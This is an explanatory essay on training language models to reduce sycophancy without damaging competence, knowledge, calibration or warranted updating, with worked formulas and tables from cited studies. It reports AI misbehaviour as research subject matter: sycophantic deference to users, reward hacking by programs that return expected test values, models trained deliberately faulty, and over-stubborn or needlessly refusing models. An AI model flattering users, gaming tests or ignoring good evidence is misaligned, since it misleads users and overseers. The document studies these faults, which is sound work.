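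This example again uses the reference model of case A, with a reward that triples the weight of agreeing answers and doubles the weight of short ones. The weights are 1 for a long correction, 2 for a short correction, 3 for long agreement and 6 for short agreement. The average weight is 3.75 for agreement and 1.25 for correction, so the penalty is (1/β) × log 3, which divides the weight of each agreeing answer by 3.

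| Answer | Reference | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, long | 30% | 10.9% | 24% |
| Correction, short | 10% | 7.3% | 16% |
| Agreement, long | 45% | 49.1% | 36% |
| Agreement, short | 15% | 32.7% | 24% |
| All agreement | 60% | 81.8% | 60% |
| All short answers | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Ordinary training makes the model briefer and more sycophantic. The penalty removes the added sycophancy and keeps the brevity.

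But the corrected model still agrees with the false belief 60% of the time. The theorem guarantees that training won't make sycophancy worse, but a developer who wants to reduce it needs a lower cap, for which the proof also holds. To reduce agreement to 10% here, the penalty has to divide the agreeing weights by 40.5 instead of 3. The share of short answers is again 40%.

Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. If the detector mistakes true beliefs for false ones, training will penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Neutral wording is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and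 training may push the model toward responses that the detector misclassifies.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder methods do.

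### When training misses the target

The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could set the probabilities for one question without touching any other. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known equation for the effect. With N training prompts, no KL penalty and very small steps of plain gradient training,

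rate of change of log p(y | x) = (1/N) × Σ Cov( r(x′, y′), K )

The sum runs over every training prompt x′, and each covariance is over the model's answers y′ to that prompt. K measures how much a weight change that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. If every answer to x earns the same reward, the term for x is zero, because a constant has zero covariance with anything. The terms for the other prompts remain, so training on them can still change the model's answers to x.

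Li and colleagues measured this in a model small enough for them to compute every probability. The model answered 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, a flawed checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. Both earned the same reward, so under the formula the ratio of their probabilities should not have changed. Before training, the wrong answer had about 12.8% of the total probability the model gave to the two accepted answers.

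- When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, its share fell to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems taught the model to avoid it.
- When the same wrong answer was acceptable on all 64 problems, its share averaged 16.0% after training, with wide variation between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points.
- When each problem had its own separate parameters, the number of problems that accepted a wrong answer made almost no difference.

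Even with separate parameters, the odds did not stay fixed, because plain gradient steps favour whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more likely. Training also often uses little or no KL penalty, which moves it further from the formula's conditions.

Larger models show spillover too, though its cause is harder to establish. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened one trait at a time in three open models, then scored all 24 traits in their set. The other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the chosen one. For example, fine-tuning the models to be more cooperative also made them comply more with harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait changed some scores.

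Shared weights can't explain all of this, since the ratio was similar when the researchers changed a trait by prompting the model instead of training it. Some traits are also naturally related, and an answer written to show one trait usually contains hints of others. Hunter and colleagues could not separate these causes.

### When the reward is wrong

Training that reaches its target exactly can still do harm if the reward is a poor measure of quality. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the score the large reward model gave it first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not improve that score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues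 warn that this may depend on their settings.

A wrong reward also shifts odds that should be preserved. Case B assumed that the reward ignored length. A reward model trained on people's choices would probably have many long corrections beating short agreeing answers in its data, and could learn to favour length itself. Long corrections would then become more likely relative to short corrections too. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which preference training picks up such a feature. Either the preferred answers have more of it on average, or it tends to accompany a feature that does matter. Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't help, because the new data contain the same pattern.

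They remedy this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen at random. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. An answer's implied reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Two answers therefore have equal implied rewards exactly when training has left the odds between them unchanged. Each tie pulls the model back towards the old odds for that pair, more strongly the further the odds have moved.

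Moya and colleagues found that a small set of well-chosen ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random set. One of their selection rules takes the pairs whose odds have moved most. But to write the pairs, the developer must first decide which features should make no difference.

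## Choosing the properties to protect

A protected property is one that the training must not damage. Developers usually name competence, factual knowledge and instruction-following. Standard tests exist for each, but a model can earn points on them for the fault that the training is meant to remove. Removing the fault can then lower the score, so successful training can fail a requirement that the score hold steady.

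### Competence

Competence is the ability to get a task right, such as solving an equation or writing a working program. Developers measure it with problems that have known answers. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) uses a typical set: MMLU-Pro and GPQA for academic questions, BBH for reasoning puzzles, and MATH for competition problems.

The scoring can introduce the fault. Coding benchmarks run a model's program against tests, and a model can pass some tests by reward hacking, for example by writing a program that just returns the expected values. Suppose the reference model passes 70 of 100 problems, 12 of them this way. A new model that honestly solves the other 58 but not those 12 has lost no competence, but it scores 12 points lower. Adding tests that the hacked programs fail would give both models a score of 58.

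Scoring can also make a change of format look like a loss of ability. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model and tested how well it extracted details from text written like company filings. Partway through training, its average accuracy was 61.6% under exact-match scoring. Most of the apparent errors were answers such as "1" where the key had "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% when either form was accepted. A company whose software needs the exact wording should protect the format too, but as a separate property.

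### Factual knowledge

A model's factual knowledge is the set of facts it can supply or recognise. Researchers usually test it by asking short questions and counting the answers that contain the right name. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models (models straight from pretraining) and their post-trained versions about 22,000 such questions. The post-trained versions scored 8 to 11 points lower.

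That may not be forgetting, because the score measures only what a model says. A scorer that searches for the right name marks "I don't know" as wrong and lucky guesses as right. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) argues from a study of political censorship in Chinese models that alignment often changes the step between recognising a concept and choosing how to respond. A model may therefore retain a fact that it no longer states.

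To separate knowing from saying, a tester can put each question to both models in three ways:

- in ordinary wording, with "I don't know" allowed
- with an instruction to give a best guess
- as a choice between several answers, one of them correct

If the new model declines the ordinary question but gets the other two versions right, it has probably kept the fact and changed only its response. If it fails all three versions where the reference model succeeded, it has probably lost the fact. The comparison needs many questions, because guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time.

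### Instruction-following

Instruction-following means doing what the user asked, within any limits the user set on length, language or format. IFEval, which Hu and colleagues also use, contains only requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

A judge that rates whether an answer gave users what they wanted may count sycophancy as obedience. Suppose a user writes, "My essay is excellent, isn't it? Answer in two sentences." This message contains an instruction about length and an opinion about the essay. Two sentences of praise and two sentences of criticism both follow the instruction, but the judge may mark the criticism down because the user seemed to want praise.

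A request for a speech claiming that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is different, because the model can write the speech without adopting the belief. A tester can distinguish following an instruction from deferring to an opinion by keeping the instruction and reversing the opinion, so that the user now calls the essay terrible. The answer should still be two sentences long, and the verdict should change only if the user has given a good reason.

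### The alignment tax

Researchers often call the damage that alignment does to other properties the alignment tax. The term originally had a wider meaning. The EA Forum entry *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, and GreaterWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Papers now mostly use the term for a drop in benchmark scores, but some use it for other losses, so two figures for "the tax" may measure different things.

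Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical definition. Training shifts a model's internal activations by some amount, up to a limit B that stands in for the KL penalty. Safety improves as the activations move in one direction, and a capability improves as they move in another. If α is the angle between these directions, the largest safety gain ΔS that is compatible with a capability change ΔC is

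ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

Young's tax rate for the capability is cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. Training that moves straight in the safety direction gains the full B in safety at either angle, but it raises the capability by 0.5B at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5B at 120 degrees. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and the capability are linked, but not whether safety training raises or lowers the capability.

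The formula also gives a reason not to require that a capability stay exactly the same. Setting ΔC to zero cuts the safety gain to 0.87B at both angles. At 60 degrees, this gives up some safety to prevent the capability from improving. A rule that prohibited only losses would have allowed both the full safety gain and the capability gain.

Young also splits the tax rate into two parts. One arises because a model must fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If their directions are random, this part is about the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions, so 100 capabilities in 4,096 dimensions give about 0.024. It shrinks as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast. The other part comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation.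 This is theory, without new measurements, and it assumes small changes and properties that correspond to straight directions inside the model.

#### Uneven losses across tasks

The model Yuan trained shows how much the damage can vary between tasks. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation with an extra term to keep the preferred answers likely. Most pairs favoured long, detailed analysis over a shorter, vaguer version, and the rest favoured the right software tool over a wrong one. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each resulting model on three tasks of 160 items. Before most of the runs, Yuan had decided to call a task preserved if its score changed by no more than 5 points in either direction.

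| Task | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a text | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a command for a software tool | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a query under one of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Only the extraction task passed. The average loss across the three tasks was 11.4 points, which doesn't describe any one of them well. On the sorting task, the final models chose a wrong label 25.8% of the time and gave no valid label 10.6% of the time. The rate of answers with no valid label had peaked at 19.6% partway through training, when the models invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Inventing labels is a failure to follow the instruction, whereas the wrong choices suggest that the models got worse at the task itself.

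Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because its one-label answers differ most from the long answers that training favoured, but three tasks are too few to confirm this. The study also used one small model and no safety data, so its figures are a poor guide to the size of the loss in a safety run. The differences between tasks are still a good reason to report each one separately. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), which covers four models, also found that interventions with similar gains on the intended value had very different effects on other values.

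### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gets 42 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 20 of 40 right at 50% confidence. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

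This model could bring its ECE to zero by reporting 62% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer, but users then couldn't use its confidence to tell which answers to doubt. A tester should therefore also check how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on any of nine recent model releases.

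Post-training can make a model's calibration much worse while changing its accuracy little. Hu and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose for some and fell for others, by at most 3 points, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66.

The models Huang and colleagues tested also became overconfident. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. The researchers attribute most of this increase to the changed weights. But in a separate test of three pairs of base and post-trained models, removing the chat formatting from the prompts eliminated about half of the increase in one pair and most of it in the other two.

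Other results complicate the picture:

- In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly lowered its ECE, because accuracy rose. Training it to imitate its own correct answers restored calibration.
- *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when they answer at once, but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reason first.
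- According to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), post-trained models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in words than in their token probabilities.

A developer therefore has to say which kind of confidence to protect. Users of a chatbot see only its words, but a company that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer may rely on token probabilities.

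Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished one, so they measure the effect of all its post-training. The reference model for a safety run has usually had much of that training already, so the run itself may do far less damage. The same caution applies to the next results.

### Predicting how people behave

Researchers and companies use language models to forecast what voters, customers or negotiators will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether alignment affects this ability. They took 120 open base models and their aligned versions, showed each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and recorded the probabilities it gave to choices such as "accept" and "reject". They compared these probabilities with 10,050 real decisions from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation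 and repeated two-player games. Two other datasets covered games played once and choices between lotteries. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better, leaving out pairs that gave no usable predictions.

| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Their explanation is that aligned models expect people to behave the way people think they should. This expectation works for simple choices, but people bluff and retaliate when a game lasts several rounds. The same switch appeared within the bargaining games, where aligned models did better in the first round (61 pairs to 32) and base models did better in later rounds (82 to 4).

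The researchers conclude that aligned models keep the relevant knowledge but express different parts of it, since a general loss would have hurt them on every task. Even if the knowledge survives, a simple request doesn't bring it out. When the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do, base models still won by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite on SimBench, a test of how well models simulate human behaviour. A post-trained model scored 18.2 and its base model 7.7. The tasks differ, so both results may hold. A company that uses a model to rehearse negotiations should protect its ability to simulate people and test it on games with several rounds. A model doesn't need to behave badly to do well on such a test, because it can predict that someone will bluff without bluffing itself.

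### Safeguards already in place

Training for one alignment aim can undo another. A run that reduces needless refusals may also make the model more likely to help with crimes, so the developer should protect the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of this tendency because it counts needless refusals as successes. The developer needs to measure refusals on a separate set of clearly harmful requests.

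Trying to protect one property can also damage a safeguard. Hu and colleagues restored calibration by blending a post-trained model's weights with those of its base model. For one Llama model, a blend of 90% post-trained and 10% base weights cut expected calibration error on BIG-Bench Hard from 0.198 to 0.074 and kept accuracy at about 51%. But in their safety tests, toxicity increased as the base model's share of the blend grew.

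### A test for choosing properties

A developer who protected everything would be back at the identity rule. A property belongs on the list if it meets three conditions:

1. It is valuable apart from the fault.
2. The developer can measure it without rewarding the fault.
3. This training could plausibly damage it.

User approval fails the second condition when the training targets sycophancy, because flattery raises approval. The developer could instead measure whether users completed their task. The third condition keeps the list short. A developer training a model to refuse weapons requests has little reason to test its forecasts of negotiations, unless a trial run or earlier work shows an effect. But this condition relies on foreseeing side effects, and researchers did not foresee emergent misalignment, so the developer still needs a broad comparison with the reference model.

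### A doubtful case: variety of answers

Post-training often makes a model's answers more alike. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions with a base Qwen model and on 28.5% with the post-trained version. This matters because one common way to catch errors is to sample several answers and look for disagreement.

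The size of the effect is uncertain. Four other post-trained models had figures between 0.5% and 5.5%. When Liu let the Qwen model write longer answers to 50 of the questions, its figure fell from 32% to 8%, partly because long texts overlap less. The models were small, with weights compressed to four bits.

Studies also differ on whether tuning increases or reduces variety, depending on how they define it. One study summarised in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) found that instruction tuning increased the variety of words but reduced the variety of meanings. In another, on open-ended programming, preference-tuned models wrote less varied code but produced a greater variety of valid programs, mainly because more of their programs were valid.

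Suppose the planned training is meant to reduce fabrication. When asked for the date of a treaty, the reference model gives the correct date 70% of the time and each of three invented dates 10% of the time. Successful training would reduce these four answers to the correct one. Variety has no value here, and a requirement to keep it would preserve the invented dates.

A request for a short story is different, because people want different stories. Variety also matters where reasonable people disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that aligned models reflect a narrower range of society's views. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) treats uniform answers as harmful in some tasks and desirable in others. Variety therefore meets the first condition only for open-ended requests.

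To meet the second, the developer should count different answers only if they are good enough to use. In one comparison of a Llama base model with its aligned version, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that the base model was about three times as diverse, while the aligned model's answers scored nearly six times higher for quality. Some of the base model's variety probably came from bad answers. If the reference model writes ten different stories, four of them incoherent, and the new model writes seven different coherent ones, total variety has fallen from ten to seven, but useful variety has risen from six to seven.

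The third condition is less clear. A reward that responds only to fabrication should not change the relative odds of two good stories, but learned rewards and shared weights can still shift them. In one series of models that Liu tested, preference training raised the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 1.5% to 4.0%. This makes damage to variety plausible. The developer should protect the variety of usable answers to open-ended requests, and state before training that invented alternatives to a fact may disappear.

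## Reducing sycophancy without making the model stubborn

When a developer trains a model against sycophancy, the permitted change (the one the developer accepts before training) is that the model defers less to claims the user doesn't support. But the training can also damage warranted updating, which is changing an answer because the conversation supplied good evidence. Tests of competence, knowledge and instruction-following don't cover warranted updating, so the damage is easy to miss.

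Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1648 and the user replies, "I think it was 1659." That reply is a weak reason to switch, but the model should switch if the user pastes in the treaty's first page with 1659 printed on it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model can follow credible evidence to a wrong answer, or reach the right one by accepting an unsupported guess.

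How far a model should move also depends on how sure it was. Suppose it gives its own answer to a four-option question a probability of 70% and each other option 10%. A source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly, names one of the other options. By Bayes' rule, that option's probability becomes

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.033) ≈ 0.75

so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the result is 0.25, and the model should keep its answer. It should also keep its answer against the better source if it started out 99% sure.

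### Deference to users and to better sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave multiple-choice academic questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In the main experiments they kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error tempting, they used the wrong option that another model rated most likely. The wrong answer stayed the same while its source varied:

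- the user
- someone without credentials, such as a friend
- an expert, such as a professor
- a textbook or other reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

The models followed false claims from all of these sources. Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the user did so somewhat more often than a person without credentials. When the prompt included a source's past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%), the models followed the more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

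If the models agreed with users mainly to win approval, hiding the answer from the user should have weakened the effect. The researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, and checked that the models understood this, but the effect changed little.

They then added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, but where the user or the source now endorsed the right answer. These made up half the questions in the next comparison.

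| How often the model adopts a claim | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the user | 21% | 78% |
| From a credible source | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 would rank far ahead of Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it often ignored good sources too. A credible source raised its adoption rate by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, which deferred too readily to users. Some of Opus 5's resistance may be justified, because a model with good reason to be confident should change its answer less often. The resistance is harder to justify on the half of the questions where Opus 5 started with a wrong answer.

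The researchers also tried simple remedies that didn't involve training. They gave each model instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and in two open models they also steered the internal activations away from deference. Remedies that made a model adopt the user's claims less often also made it adopt the credible source's claims less often. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

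### Removing 1,000 weights

To test whether sycophancy and updating depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed weights from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they collected 512 examples in which it gave in to an unsupported claim by the user. They then estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would increase the loss ℓ on those answers, making them less likely:

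estimated change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They made a similar estimate on 512 examples of ordinary behaviour, half factual questions and half general instructions, and left unchanged the weights that mattered most for those examples. Among the remaining weights, they zeroed the 1,000 with the highest sycophancy scores, about one in ten million.

The table shows the effects. The second row averages the paper's twelve general tests. The last two rows give the shift in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the asserted answer.

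| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user on new questions | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Average of general tests | 64.8 → 64.4 | 57.4 → 57.4 |
| Shift towards a wrong answer from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Shift towards a right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

Pruning removed more than half of Llama's useful shift towards reliable sources, but only about a third of its harmful shift towards the user. A correct statement from a reliable source typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 before pruning and by about 17 afterwards. Qwen lost a quarter of its useful shift and two fifths of its harmful one.

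The general tests gave almost no sign of this loss. Qwen lost between three and four points on one knowledge test and one coding test, but gains on other tests offset this in the average. Neither model got much worse even at tasks that required learning made-up labels from examples in the prompt. None of the twelve tests gives a model a reason to revise an answer, so none could detect the damage. A developer who protected only competence and knowledge would have approved both pruned models. Developers therefore also need to protect and test the useful ability closest to the target fault, which here is revising an answer when there is good reason to.

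In a second experiment, the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the sycophancy set. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the match was 85% and 70%, and when they selected for plain factual recall, it was about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but not all, so training may be able to separate them.

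These results concern factual claims. Pruning did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or emotional validation, the main complaints about the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Training that targets those faults needs separate tests.

### What training does to updating

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about training. The researchers asked four open models questions and followed each with either an unsupported wrong answer or a note containing evidence for the right one. They measured yielding, the share of right answers that a model abandoned under pressure, and updating, the share of wrong answers that it corrected after reading the note. The note was presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim.

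The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train each model to keep its right answers under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates also fell. They also tried joint training, which added examples of changing a wrong answer in response to evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets, in percentage points.

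| Dataset and training | Yielding | Updating from a reference | Updating from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, hold firm | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact checking, joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Little-known facts, hold firm | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Little-known facts, joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Word problems, hold firm | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Word problems, joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

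The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On little-known facts, training the model to hold firm improved all three measures. Joint training repaired the damage on fact checking, but it made the model worse at yielding on word problems. Across all models and datasets, Ma and colleagues found that joint training failed to improve both abilities in seven of 16 cases. Including examples of good updating is therefore sensible, but the developer still has to test the result.

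#### Users who are right but offer no evidence

Stubbornness can also affect users who are right but can't prove it. Beigi, Shen and colleagues tested for this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025). They took 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, added a hesitant suggestion of the right answer from the user, and counted how often the models accepted it. They compared four methods:

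- **Step-by-step prompting** asks the model to reason before answering.
- **Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning** trains it on written examples of disagreement with false claims.
- **GRPO** is reinforcement learning that, in this comparison, rewards only the final answer.
- **SMART**, their own method, searches through many lines of reasoning and also rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer.

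The table shows these acceptance rates alongside accuracy on a separate test in which the user's question contains an error. Each cell lists results for LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in that order.

| Method | Right suggestions accepted (%) | Accuracy despite a user's error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 75.2 / 60.9 / 73.3 | 4.2 / 9.3 / 7.5 |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 35.2 / 27.4 / 46.7 | 20.1 / 23.8 / 21.6 |
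| GRPO | 47.8 / 35.9 / 50.2 | 28.0 / 31.4 / 37.0 |
| SMART | 72.1 / 64.8 / 79.6 | 48.4 / 42.6 / 50.3 |

Step-by-step prompting looks excellent in the first column only because the model accepted nearly every suggestion, including wrong ones. Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning reduced errors somewhat, but the fine-tuned models rejected most correct suggestions. SMART did well on both tests, so a model can resist errors without rejecting corrections. Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rates for the untrained models, so their results can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how much each one reduced acceptance.

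A hesitant suggestion is also weak evidence, so the model has to recheck the question before accepting it, which takes room to write. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Lee challenged small open models with a bare "are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

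If a is the accuracy of the first answers, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, the challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy, so with long replies it gained 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or about 5.7 points. With short replies it lost 1.3 points. At the same long-reply rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 8 points, because it would have more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

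Lee concludes that the apparent conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut the model's reasoning short. The behavioural tests of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 let the models answer only with an option letter, so they may overstate this conflict. However, Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenges to their answers contained no evidence.

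### Consistency training

Consistency training addresses sycophancy by training the model to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt, one with the user's opinion and one without. This differs from the identity rule, which compares two models on the same prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the two versions the wrapped and clean prompts. For example, a clean prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and offer two options, and the wrapped version would add that the user likes the wrong option.

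They tested two methods. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt and is then fine-tuned to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the starting model's activations on the clean prompt, over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

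A question with the user's opinion attached is a benign input, but training against sycophancy aims to change the model's answer to it. Successful training therefore violates the requirement that the model stay unchanged on benign inputs. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion: before / BCT / ACT (%) | MMLU: before / BCT / ACT (%) |
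|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.7 / 64.0 | 61.0 / 61.6 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 80.0 / 82.4 | 76.9 / 78.7 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 74.0 / 73.3 | 65.9 / 66.0 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 79.5 / 80.1 | 81.4 / 82.3 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 89.2 / 86.7 | 90.3 / 89.1 / 87.8 |

BCT improved resistance to sycophancy by 10 to 13 points on the Gemma models and by 3 on Gemini, with little change in MMLU scores. It mattered that the training answers came from the current model itself, because training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 lowered its MMLU score to 66.4%.

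Neither column measures whether the model still changes its answer when it has good reason to, so the training could have damaged that ability unnoticed. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. In their training pairs the user always preferred a wrong answer, so a model could do well by ignoring every claim, or even by avoiding whatever the user suggested. One of their illustrative cues is that a maths expert usually picks a certain option, and an expert's view deserves some weight. A developer can reduce these risks by including pairs in which the user suggests the right answer, and separate examples in which evidence should change the answer.

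#### When the copied answer is bad

The method assumes that the answer to the clean prompt is good. Africa and Mani applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT, to their deliberately faulty models. On average, BCT reduced reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 10.0 points, while ACT reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points but raised sycophancy by 18.8 points.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the Google DeepMind results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with normally aligned models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already systematically sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and training copied this. The starting model also mattered in their Llama comparison, where consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models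 but barely changed it in instruction-tuned ones (−0.2). They therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

The essay example shows the same problem without a deliberately faulty model. Consistency training could stop the reference model from praising the essay more when the user sounds proud, but the target would still be its usual 90% praise. Similarly, if the model gets a clean factual question wrong, training teaches it to repeat the error when a user disagrees. The developer can check factual answers against a key before using them as training targets, but for essay feedback, someone has to judge the clean answers or write better ones.

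### A four-cell test

To avoid penalizing a model for changing its answer with good reason, a sycophancy test has to vary both whether the user is right and whether the user offers good evidence. In each condition, the user disputes an answer the model has already given.

| | Good evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **User right, model wrong** | Switch, and say which evidence settled the question | Recheck, and switch only if the check supports the user |
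| **User wrong, model right** | Weigh the evidence, point out any flaw, and become less sure or switch if it is strong enough | Recheck, keep the answer and explain why |

The two cells without evidence can contain identical messages, so the model can tell them apart only by using its own knowledge. The tester should therefore measure the gap between the model's switch rates in the two cells. This gap is zero for a model that never switches and for one that always does. In Lee's experiment with long replies, Qwen3-4B changed 43.2% of its wrong answers and 13.6% of its right ones, a gap of about 30 points. With short replies, the gap was only 4 points.

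A user can be wrong and still have good evidence, such as a respected encyclopedia with a misprinted date. Grading against an answer key would count every switch to the user's answer in such cases as an error, even when the evidence warranted it. A better test varies the strength of the evidence and checks that the model moves further toward the user's answer when the source has a record of 90% accuracy than when it has one of 20%.

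The tester can build all four cells from questions with known answers. The reference model and the new model should start from the same first answers, because otherwise each would be tested on different mistakes. Both models should also be able to reason before giving a final answer.

A tester can check for sycophancy even on questions of taste, which have no right answer, by arguing each side in turn and seeing whether the model agrees with both. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with one side of the cats-or-dogs question 100% of the time and with the other side 95% of the time. On the shape of the Earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other.

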